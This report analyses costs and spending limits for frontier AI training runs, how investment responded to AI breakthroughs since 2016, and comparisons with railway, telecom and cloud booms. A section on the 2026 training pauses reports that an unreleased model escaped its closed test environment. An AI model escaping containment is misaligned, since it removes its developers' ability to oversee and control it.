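A training run of three and a half months uses up about 9 percent of the hardware's value. If the chips are a year old when the run starts, they have already lost 28 percent of their price, and the run uses up less than 7 percent of what the developer originally paid. GPT-4's training run used up 5 percent, or $40 million of an $800 million system. For some runs, one-twentieth of the hardware's cost would therefore be a better estimate than one-tenth.

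If the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a run will cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The low and high ends of the interval for the growth rate give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. These figures cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and later refinements, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. For the four models they studied closely, researchers' and engineers' pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost.

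Projections of purchase prices give much larger sums. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. If the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, 30 times as much as Colossus needs. Pilz and colleagues think chip production and investors' commitments could keep up, but that electricity is the most likely obstacle.

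Using the projected $200 billion machine for a few months would cost only about $20 billion, far less than Cotra's $233 billion for one training run. The projection also extends the recent trend and is not an estimate of the most that anyone could spend. Developers may already be ahead of that trend, which implies that the leading system will cost $16–19 billion in the second half of 2026. Abilene is estimated to cost $25–30 billion, though that includes buildings and power equipment.

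The trend may also be too slow for company systems. Government systems were among the leaders in 2019, but the performance of the leading ones has since grown 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. Cottier and colleagues looked only at the hardware behind frontier models and found that its purchase price grew 2.5-fold a year.

That difference in growth rates can produce a much higher forecast. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the growth of training systems to about 2030 and arrived at a single cluster costing more than $1 trillion, the same round figure that Jones had reached four years earlier. The price of the leading system would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to go from Colossus's $7 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2030. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore requires the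 faster of the two measured trends to continue for most of a decade, through sums that no company has ever spent on one machine, but it doesn't require a sudden change of mind among investors. A few months' training on the cluster would cost about $100 billion, still less than a third of Cotra's cap.

### What the largest runs cost now

Estimates from the measured trend and from the known hardware are similar. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4, the most expensive run in October 2026 would have an amortised cost of about $0.9 billion. By the one-tenth rule, three or four months on Colossus in 2025 would have cost about $0.7 billion, or $1 billion if its hardware cost nearly $10 billion, as Epoch AI has also estimated. By the same rule, a run that occupies the whole Abilene site in 2026 would cost $3 billion.

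The lower figures are more likely for runs that developers have already finished, because a large site usually opens in stages and its owner may use part of it for experiments and for serving customers. The $3 billion is better understood as the price of the largest run that existing hardware could support.

Cottier and colleagues took Amodei's 2024 figure of about $1 billion for a single run as an amortised cost, which would put it ahead of their trend, while Nesov took it as the price of the hardware. Amodei's prediction that a run might cost $10 billion within two years does not resolve the disagreement, because that sum falls between the cost of a run at Abilene and the price of the site.

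### What the expected returns would justify

*GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model behind the $25 trillion figure, addresses how much a developer ought to spend if AI became far more valuable, which past growth cannot show. In the model, investment pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research. These increase "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, so output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. The model solves for the path of saving and investment that gives people the most consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less.

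*GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. Without them, the best plan in a model of this kind would be to build enormous amounts of computing at once. In a common textbook version, the extra cost rises with the square of the speed of expansion. Suppose that doubling the stock of chips and data centres in a year adds 10 percent to the price of the new equipment. Making the stock ten times larger in a year requires nine times as much new equipment, but the extra cost is 81 times as large, or 90 percent of the equipment's price. Spreading the expansion over several years avoids most of this extra cost but delays the benefits.

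Even with adjustment costs, the model's estimate is $25 trillion, which is 78 percent of US GDP and 34 times the hyperscalers' 2026 capex. Epoch AI's own researchers doubt that figure, mainly because the returns are so uncertain.

The model's design explains why the figure is so high. In the basic version, a single imaginary planner makes every decision and knows in advance how much work each increase in compute will automate, which no investor knows. The developers expect more moderate investment in an optional extension where the planner is unsure and learns from results. The planner also counts every benefit to consumers as a gain, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for. So $25 trillion is an estimate of what might be worth spending for society as a whole, under very favourable assumptions about knowledge. It also covers chip factories, research and running finished models,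 so only a fraction of it would go into any one training run.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, study a private company instead. Their company has no competitors and chooses the size of its language model and the amount of text to train it on. A larger model trained on more text is better, so customers will pay more for each token that it produces. It also costs more to train and more to run. With *E* standing for the FLOP that a dollar buys, the company's profit is

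profit = revenue from tokens − (training FLOP + FLOP used to serve customers) ÷ *E*

Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) per training token. A company does best to increase parameters and tokens in proportion, so a model twice as large needs four times the compute. Each further improvement in quality is also harder to get. Whether a larger model is worth training depends on how much more customers will pay for a better one, which nobody knows. Hao and Merrill therefore calculate the fastest growth in training spending that could still maximise profit under different assumptions about demand. They assume either that hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, or that hardware stops improving.

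| What customers will pay | Limit on yearly growth in spending if hardware keeps improving | Limit if hardware stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to quality | 7.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Rises with the logarithm of quality, so that each gain adds less | 4.1-fold | 3-fold |

They compare these limits with observed growth of fivefold a year and conclude that if hardware stalled, developers would be spending more than is profitable even on the most generous assumption. But the fivefold figure, which they took from Epoch AI, is growth in FLOP, while their limits are in dollars. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute every year, fivefold growth in compute requires only about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is within both limits that assume hardware keeps improving. The 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured in dollars is below all four limits.

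A narrower version of the conclusion still holds. If hardware stopped improving, using five times more compute every year would require spending five times more every year, which would exceed the limit in every version of the model in the table. Growth below the limits also doesn't prove that current spending is profitable, since these are upper bounds and the best rate could be lower.

A shortage of training text would change the result, because once a company has no more text to use, the best model size is fixed and cheaper hardware only lets the company train that model for less money. Competition could push spending up instead, but Hao and Merrill leave it to future work. They also leave out the possibility that better models speed up AI research, which could make a larger run worth far more than the resulting model's sales to customers.

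### How long growth could continue before the cap

If the cost of the largest run keeps growing at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach any ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If the amortised cost of a training run starts at $1 billion and grows 2.4-fold a year, it will reach 1 percent of today's US GDP in about six and a half years. The same calculation for the purchase price starts at $10 billion, the price of a machine on which a training run would cost $1 billion.

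| Cost measured | Starting cost | Yearly growth | Years to reach $320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | $1 billion | 2.4-fold | 6.6 |
| Amortised, low end of the interval | $1 billion | 2.0-fold | 8.3 |
| Amortised, high end of the interval | $1 billion | 2.9-fold | 5.4 |
| Purchase price, trend for frontier models | $10 billion | 2.5-fold | 3.8 |
| Purchase price, trend for leading supercomputers | $10 billion | 1.9-fold | 5.4 |

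GDP growth of 4 percent a year would raise the ceiling, but it would add only about four months to the first result.

Measuring cost by the hardware's purchase price instead of the run's amortised cost moves the central estimate nearly three years earlier. A $320 billion purchase is large but imaginable for a company like Amazon, which plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, and a run on that hardware would cost about $32 billion. A run with an amortised cost of $320 billion would require a $3.2 trillion machine. A developer that has to buy its own hardware would therefore reach the purchase-price limit first.

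The table below therefore gives the cost measure beside each figure. Only Cotra proposed a ceiling on spending for a single run. Most of the others extended a trend or calculated what would be worth spending.

| Author | Year | Ceiling or projection | Cost measure | Binding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, now about $320 billion | Computing used by one run | One organisation can command no more than a megaproject's share of income |
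| Lohn and Musser | 2022 | All of US GDP by June 2026, which they considered highly unlikely | Rental price of the computing | Compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 | $233 billion in 2040 | Hardware used up by one run | Growth slows to 1.6-fold a year |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $1 billion by the start of 2027 | Amortised hardware and energy | Growth of 2.4-fold a year continues |
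| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | More than $1 trillion by about 2030 | Purchase price of one cluster | Rapid growth continues through the decade |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | $200 billion by June 2030 | Purchase price of one system's hardware | Growth of 1.9-fold a year continues and power is available |
| *GATE* | 2025 | $25 trillion now | All investment in AI | A planner with perfect foresight counts every benefit to society |
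| Hao and Merrill | 2026 | No fixed sum; growth of at most 3-fold to 4.7-fold a year if hardware stalls | Spending on training | A monopolist maximises profit |

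## How investors and governments have reacted to AI breakthroughs since 2016

People who expect a sudden jump in AI budgets assume that a striking enough result would persuade investors or governments to spend far more. AI has produced several striking results since 2016. Politicians and executives have usually responded within days or months by announcing large sums, often for projects they were already planning. Total spending has risen later, and so far it has at most roughly doubled in a year.

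Nvidia's data centre revenue is the most convenient measure of AI spending over the decade, because the company publishes it every quarter and most of it now comes from AI chips. It excludes the chips that Google designs for itself, and it rises with prices as well as quantities. The table compares the quarter around each breakthrough with the same quarter one and two years later.

| Breakthrough | First large response | Delay | Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue | 12 months later | 24 months later |
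|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | South Korea pledges 1 trillion won | 2 days | $0.14 billion | 2.9 times | 4.9 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Nothing comparable | – | $1.75 billion | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion in OpenAI | 54 days | $3.8 billion | 3.8 times | 8 times |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Stargate, up to $500 billion | 131 days | $30.8 billion | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |
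| Coding agents, from late 2025 | Higher capex plans for 2026 | No clear start | $51.2 billion | 2.1 times | Not yet known |

### AlphaGo and GPT-3

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that her government would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years. The government hoped companies would add another 2.5 trillion won.

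South Korea's funding pledge after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 is the fastest government response on record, but it came to only about $170 million a year. Officials had reportedly been preparing an AI plan before the match, and it was unclear how much of the money was new. That summer, seven Korean companies founded a joint research institute with capital of 21 billion won (less than $20 million).

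China reacted more slowly. The State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017, 16 months after Lee's defeat and two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The plan set a target, not a budget, of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the size of the core AI industry by 2030. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later estimated that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, but nobody knows how much of that spending was due to AlphaGo's victories.

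Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue nearly tripled in the year after AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, rising by more than $260 million. South Korea's AI funding pledge averaged about $43 million a quarter over five years. Most of Nvidia's growth must have come from other sources, mainly cloud companies that were already buying chips for image recognition, speech and translation.

The hundredfold projects that Jones expected after GPT-3 did not appear. Microsoft licensed the model in September 2020, but had made its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI a year earlier. The four hyperscalers' capex rose by about a third, from roughly $98 billion in 2020 to $130 billion in 2021. But Amazon accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, largely because it was expanding its warehouses and delivery network for pandemic shopping.

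### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced an investment in the company that the press put at $10 billion. The two companies had reportedly been negotiating since at least October, so ChatGPT may have affected the size of the deal more than the decision to make one. Microsoft paid in instalments, and by September 2025 it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI since 2019.

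Chip orders rose next. In May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia forecast $11 billion of revenue for the following quarter, while analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its data-centre revenue reached $14.5 billion in the quarter to October 2023, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier.

The four hyperscalers' total capex was about $155 billion in both 2022 and 2023. Meta had planned to spend $34–39 billion in 2023 but spent $28 billion, and Amazon cut back on warehouses. The hyperscalers paid for AI chips partly by buying less of other things, and start-ups and smaller cloud companies bought many of the remaining chips. The hyperscalers' total capex began to climb only around the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and reached $250 billion in 2024.

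This matters for the spending overhang because companies can move money within a budget faster than they can enlarge the budget. But they can redirect only what they would have spent on other things, such as warehouses. Most of the hyperscalers' capex now goes to AI, so they could not redirect spending to the same extent after a future breakthrough.

### Reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Stargate

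In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had said that the computing for the final training run of R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million.

Investors took this as a sign that developers might need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $590 billion of market value. Within ten days, all four hyperscalers had confirmed or raised their spending plans. Together they planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, and they actually spent about $410 billion. They kept buying because they expected to use any savings from cheaper training to train better models and serve more customers.

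OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX made the most famous pledge of the period the day after R1's release, too soon to be a response to it. They announced Stargate, a venture to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Reports of a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI project with the same name had appeared in March 2024, six months before o1. The venture included existing projects as well as new ones. Builders had started work at Abilene in 2024, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). The Russian-language article *OpenAI, SoftBank и Oracle вложат до $500 млрд в ИИ-инфраструктуру США* (2026) reports that Oracle's Larry Ellison said at the announcement that ten data centres were already under construction in Texas.

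If the partners had spent the money evenly, they would have spent almost $220 billion by October 2026. Outsiders can trace only $81–86 billion, about a sixth of the pledge: $38 billion of construction debt for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, a loan of about $18 billion for a site in New Mexico, and the estimated $25–30 billion price of Abilene. Banks underwrote the $38 billion, then spent more than six months trying to sell it to investors, who were wary of projects that depended on one tenant. The banks eventually sold the debt at a discount, according to Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*.

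The real total could be higher, because this figure leaves out other sites and many of the chips that Oracle buys, or lower, because borrowers don't spend a loan all at once. As a rough check, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* puts the value of data-centre construction under way in Texas, for all owners, at $89.5 billion.

The New Mexico site shows how long a working data centre can take to follow a pledge. Oracle has notified the developers that power supply and permits, which are outside its control, may delay the project, and this could limit what Oracle has to pay. The $18 billion loan trades below its face value, according to the Vietnamese report *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* from Kiến Thức. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips in the last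 quarter of 2028, almost four years after the White House announcement. In Britain, OpenAI paused a much smaller Stargate project in April 2026, citing electricity prices and uncertain regulation.

European leaders made their own pledges in February 2025, about three weeks after R1. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, nearly all of it from private companies and foreign funds. Two days later the European Commission launched a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Only €50 billion of that was to be public money, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Both announcements coincided with an AI summit in Paris that had been scheduled long before R1, so leaders would probably have promised something even if R1 had not been released.

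| Pledge | Sum announced | What had visibly followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016 | 1 trillion won over five years | A joint institute with 21 billion won of private capital; share of new public money unclear |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 2023 | A reported $10 billion | $11.6 billion of $13 billion promised since 2019, by September 2025 |
| Stargate, 2025 | Up to $500 billion over four years | $81–86 billion in traceable loans and estimated site costs |
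| France, 2025 | €109 billion | Mainly private investors' intentions; no reliable total spent |
| European Union, 2025 | €200 billion | A target that includes private money; no reliable total spent |

Microsoft kept its pledge most fully. That pledge had a single funder, a named recipient and a contract, whereas the larger pledges depended on investors who had not yet agreed to invest.

### The spending forecasts for 2026

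The coding agents of 2025 and 2026, which write and test software with little supervision, improved over many releases. They have no single launch date, so their effect on spending is harder to isolate than ChatGPT's.

Wall Street's average forecast for the year's AI capex still rose by about half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). This would be the strongest evidence yet that breakthroughs can quickly increase investment if forecasts had risen only because investors learned about better models.

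Most of the increase probably came earlier. The four hyperscalers' first forecasts for 2026, which Fitzgerald dates to January, already totaled more than $640 billion. If Reuters counted roughly the same companies, about $155 billion of the $245 billion revision was analysts catching up with plans executives had already made. From January to October, the companies raised their own plans by only about $90 billion, or 14 percent. In 2025 they had exceeded their early plans by 28 percent.

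Higher prices also account for some of the increase. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports that Gartner, a research firm, expects spending on AI servers to rise 81 percent in 2027, partly because memory is more expensive. Microsoft has also mentioned memory and storage costs when explaining its plans. A company that raises its budget by 14 percent may therefore get less than 14 percent more computing.

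### Whether the training pauses changed spending

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in the second half of 2026. It paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again in September after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

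Between the two pauses, on September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman supported him. On the next trading day, an index of semiconductor companies fell almost 6 percent while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria explains the split by saying that if progress slowed, he expected the large cloud companies to "just all stop building data centers" and profit from the ones they had. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected rivals to use any pause to catch up.

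The market's reaction is hard to interpret because oil had risen above $108 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent on the same morning. Spending plans are better evidence. The four companies' planned total for 2026 was almost the same in late October as it had been in July, before either pause. Meta raised the bottom of its range. Microsoft's small cut reflected late deliveries, and an executive said the company's overall plan had not changed, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, about 50 percent more than in 2026.

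Forecasts for 2027 went up during and after the pauses:

- In late September, Goldman Sachs predicted that the five largest US hyperscalers would spend $1.2 trillion, compared with an average forecast of $1.1 trillion, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*.
- The research firm TrendForce raised its growth forecast for nine American and Chinese companies from 50 to 60 percent, which would take them past $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. On its 2026 total of $957 billion, the revision is worth about $95 billion.
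- Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects the five hyperscalers and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion and foresees no fall in demand, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. It warns that the cost of borrowing could eventually hold spending back.

Chip sales show the same pattern. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that included both the September pause and the sell-off. Customers had ordered most of those chips earlier, so the company's outlook is more informative. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, above analysts' forecast of $125 billion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*.

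The pauses had so little effect partly because they were short and affected training at one developer, while customers everywhere could still use existing models. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown even if developers temporarily stopped training new models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The companies had also committed to spending far in advance. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for the year. This is weak evidence about how a long, industry-wide halt would affect spending. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced a moratorium.

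### Demand, rivalry, finance and earlier plans

Demand from paying customers best explains the growth in 2026. Chittum reports that in the third quarter, revenue at Google's cloud division more than doubled from a year earlier, and Microsoft's main cloud business, Azure, grew 48 percent. Gartner points to faster-than-expected growth in running finished models. In this account, breakthroughs increase spending indirectly, because better models attract customers and companies build to serve them. This response is slower than the one Jones imagined, in which an impressive result is enough to persuade executives.

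Rivalry probably explains why companies keep building when their shareholders object. The four hyperscalers lost nearly $900 billion of market value after the third-quarter results, according to *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua that cites the *Financial Times*. Alphabet's shares had the worst day in their history. The companies still planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of the year. SpaceX, a newer competitor that now runs the Colossus data centres, plans to more than triple its capex, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

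Cheap borrowing poorly explains the timing of these reactions. Interest rates were near zero when GPT-3 appeared, but there was little reaction. Rates were rising quickly when ChatGPT appeared and were high again in 2026, when lenders demanded better terms for Stargate's debt. For most of the decade, the largest companies could pay from their own income, so interest rates mattered less to them than to a start-up.

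Every response since AlphaGo was partly planned before the breakthrough it followed. Korean officials already had a draft plan, Microsoft was already negotiating with OpenAI, and builders were already at work in Abilene. Each breakthrough may still have made a tentative plan firm or a small one large, but no outsider can measure that effect without knowing what executives would otherwise have approved.

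### What companies would have spent anyway

ChatGPT is the best case for trying to estimate the difference, because capex figures exist for several years before and after its release. The table compares the four hyperscalers' actual capex with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, capex stays at its 2022 level. In the other, it keeps growing by about 26 percent a year, as it did from 2020 to 2022.

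| Year | Actual capex | No growth after 2022 | Growth of 2020–22 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | $155 billion | $195 billion |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $155 billion | $245 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $155 billion | $310 billion |
| 2026 | $725 billion (planned) | $155 billion | $390 billion |

ChatGPT's estimated effect on spending in 2024 is $5 billion if spending would otherwise have kept growing as before, and $95 billion if it would have stopped growing. The true figure is probably in between, because warehouses built during the pandemic inflated the earlier growth and a complete halt was never likely. By 2026, the gap between actual spending and these two projections is $335 billion and $570 billion, respectively. But that gap also includes the effects of every later model, growing demand from cloud customers and higher prices, so it is no longer an estimate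 of ChatGPT's effect.

The effects of the other events can only be estimated more roughly. Without AlphaGo, South Korea would probably have spent some of the same money under a less ambitious plan. GPT-3 had no effect visible in the totals. For 2025, Microsoft had announced an $80 billion programme before Stargate or R1. The four companies exceeded their early plans for the year by $90 billion, which is a generous upper limit on the effect of news during the year. For 2026, the equivalent limit is about $240 billion measured from analysts' January forecast, but only about $85 billion measured from the companies' own.

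### How large a response to expect in a year

The four hyperscalers' capex did not grow in 2023, then rose by about 61 percent in 2024, 64 percent in 2025 and 77 percent in 2026. TrendForce's wider group of nine companies is on course for 106 percent growth in 2026. After ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew almost fourfold in a year, from an annual rate of only $15 billion. It later roughly doubled from an annual rate of about $205 billion in late 2025.

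Total AI investment could plausibly grow 1.6-fold to 2.1-fold in a year when investors are enthusiastic. A smaller budget might grow fourfold, especially if companies can take the money from other projects. Even the 2.1-fold figure includes what companies would have spent without a new breakthrough. The 2026 revision suggests that a year's news adds at most 50% to the spending analysts already expected.

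A tenfold jump in one year would be far outside this range. At the 2026 rate of growth, the hyperscalers would need four years to increase their capex tenfold. The strongest reason to allow for a larger response is that no result so far has convinced investors that AI can do most paid work. A system that clearly could would offer much larger potential profits than ChatGPT did, so the five earlier events are weak evidence of how investors would react to it.

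## How fast railways, telecom networks and cloud computing were financed

AI has attracted large sums for only about a decade, which is too short a record to rule out a much bigger jump in spending. Three earlier booms in which private investors paid for expensive new networks can be compared with AI: railways in the 19th century, telecommunications in the late 1990s and cloud computing from about 2010. Spending did not rise tenfold in two years from an already large base in any of the three. British railways came closest, with a sixfold rise.

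### Britain's railway mania

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, considers the British railway mania of the 1840s the greatest technology mania in history by many measures. The figures below come from his 2010 paper, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, or are calculated from its totals.

| Year | Miles of line Parliament authorised | Spending on railways | Share of GDP | Miles added to the network |
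|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 105 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 104 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 293 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 595 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 909 |

Railway companies needed Parliament's authorisation to force landowners to sell, so authorisations show what promoters hoped to build. Authorisations rose 30-fold between 1843 and 1845, while spending less than tripled. Companies usually began construction about a year after authorisation and took several more years to finish. Authorisations therefore peaked in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848, when the network grew by 1,400 miles.

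Nearly all the money for the railways came from private individuals, who paid in instalments. An investor put down a deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company "called" for it. On average, the deposit was less than 10 percent of what the investor would eventually owe, according to *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010). At the market's peak, almost 200 new railways had listed their shares, but the deposits would have fully paid for fewer than 20.

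Shareholders paid the rest of the money slowly. By April 1846, they had paid about 63 percent of the share capital authorised in 1844 and 39 percent of that authorised in 1845, according to figures for unpaid capital that a minister gave the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*. The promoters of another 519 railway bills awaiting a decision wanted to raise £304 million, more than half of Britain's yearly GDP. The minister warned that this total was illusory because many of the lines would compete with each other. Railway companies spent £30 million in 1846.

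Some of the spending also went into higher prices. The minister quoted the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who thought one line would cost 50 percent more to build than it would have a year earlier.

Historians differ on the size of the boom. Campbell cites estimates by the economic historian B. R. Mitchell that put railway investment at 5.7 percent of GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848. Odlyzko's figures for the same years work out at 5.2, 7.3 and 5.7 percent. Both series peak in 1847, at around 7 percent. All such figures are reconstructions, because nobody measured GDP at the time.

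Other investment in Britain grew during the railway boom. Total investment rose from £30 million in 1844 to £88 million in 1847, when half of it went to railways, and non-railway investment rose from £25 million to £44 million. The hyperscalers, by contrast, paid for their first purchases of AI chips after ChatGPT partly by building fewer warehouses.

Railway share prices began falling long before railway spending did. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) dates the peak of its share index to August 8, 1845. The index fell 18 percent by the end of November and 66 percent by April 1850. Yet spending more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, because companies that had already spent large sums would rather finish their lines and earn a little than abandon them and earn nothing. The recent fall in hyperscalers' share prices is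 therefore weak evidence that these companies will soon spend less.

The calls for money became harder to meet as the economy worsened. A parliamentary committee listed the scale of railway investment among the causes of a financial crisis in 1847, and in October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. New lines had brought in less traffic than promoters expected, and revenue per mile fell by almost a quarter between 1845 and 1849. According to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), by the early 1850s companies had built only about half of the 8,000 miles Parliament approved during the mania.

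Odlyzko blames a "collective hallucination" in which investors ignored reliable figures from which they could have learned that there would be too little traffic. Campbell instead attributes the movement of share prices mainly to changes in the dividends that established railways paid. He and Turner also dispute the idea that the money came from gullible amateurs. In Parliament's lists of subscribers, merchants supplied about 31 percent of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical gullible investors, supplied 1.2 percent. If Campbell and Turner are right about who invested, business experience doesn't stop people from paying for far more capacity than customers will use.

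In a smaller boom in the 1830s, railway spending rose from £1.6 million in 1835 to £11 million in 1839, or about 2 percent of GDP. Share prices collapsed partway through, but the lines later earned good returns, so investors in the 1840s had reason to think that the sceptics had been wrong before. Similarly, if the data centres of 2024–2026 prove very profitable, investors may be readier to pay for a larger AI expansion and slower to notice when it has gone too far.

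### American railroads after the Civil War

American railroads grew for much longer. The network had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at its peak in 1916, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). It grew by an average of 7.5 percent a year from 1850 to 1890.

Construction was much less steady than this average suggests. Railroads laid about 1,000 miles of new track in 1865, the last year of the Civil War, and more than 7,000 in the busiest year of the early 1870s. This sevenfold rise took six or seven years and started from a low wartime base. American and European investors bought railroad bonds, and governments helped with land and credit. The boom ended in September 1873, when Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a financial panic. Construction picked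 up again later in the decade, and the network kept expanding.

Data on railway spending in this period are poor. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, estimates that it peaked at 6 percent of US GDP in 1870, but he gives no figure for any other year. His estimate is plausible given the British figures but too uncertain for a precise comparison.

### Telecommunications

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition. New and established carriers then raced to lay optical fibre, install switches and build mobile networks. They borrowed most of the money. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre networks in the United States alone cost about $100 billion. European mobile companies spent about €100 billion, excluding equipment, on radio spectrum licences at government auctions.

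Carriers justified this with forecasts of internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. It was actually doubling roughly every year. Over five years, traffic would grow about 300,000-fold at the claimed rate but only 32-fold at the actual rate. Engineers were also learning to send many more signals down each fibre, so carriers needed fewer new cables even for the traffic that did arrive.

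By 2002, carriers were using only a few percent of the fibre they had laid, according to common estimates from the time. Prices fell, and companies that had borrowed heavily could not pay their lenders. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, followed in July.

Telecom investment grew more slowly than railway investment did during the British railway mania. Wachter and Wachter put its peak at about 1.5 percent of US GDP, while Tunguz gives 1.2 percent for 2000. Applied to US GDP in 2000, these shares come to about $154 billion and $123 billion. A widely quoted total for 1996 to 2000 is more than $500 billion. If spending rose at a steady rate to the higher peak, it grew by at most about 28 percent a year, because faster growth would put the five-year total below $500 billion. With the lower peak, the limit is about 12 percent.

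### Cloud computing

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Facebook spent about $7 billion on capex in 2010, according to their annual reports. In 2022 they spent about $150 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter, who count Microsoft's spending by its financial year. This 21-fold increase is the largest of any boom considered here, but it took 12 years and started from only 0.05 percent of US GDP. Spending grew by an average of 29 percent a year and never much more than doubled over any two-year period.

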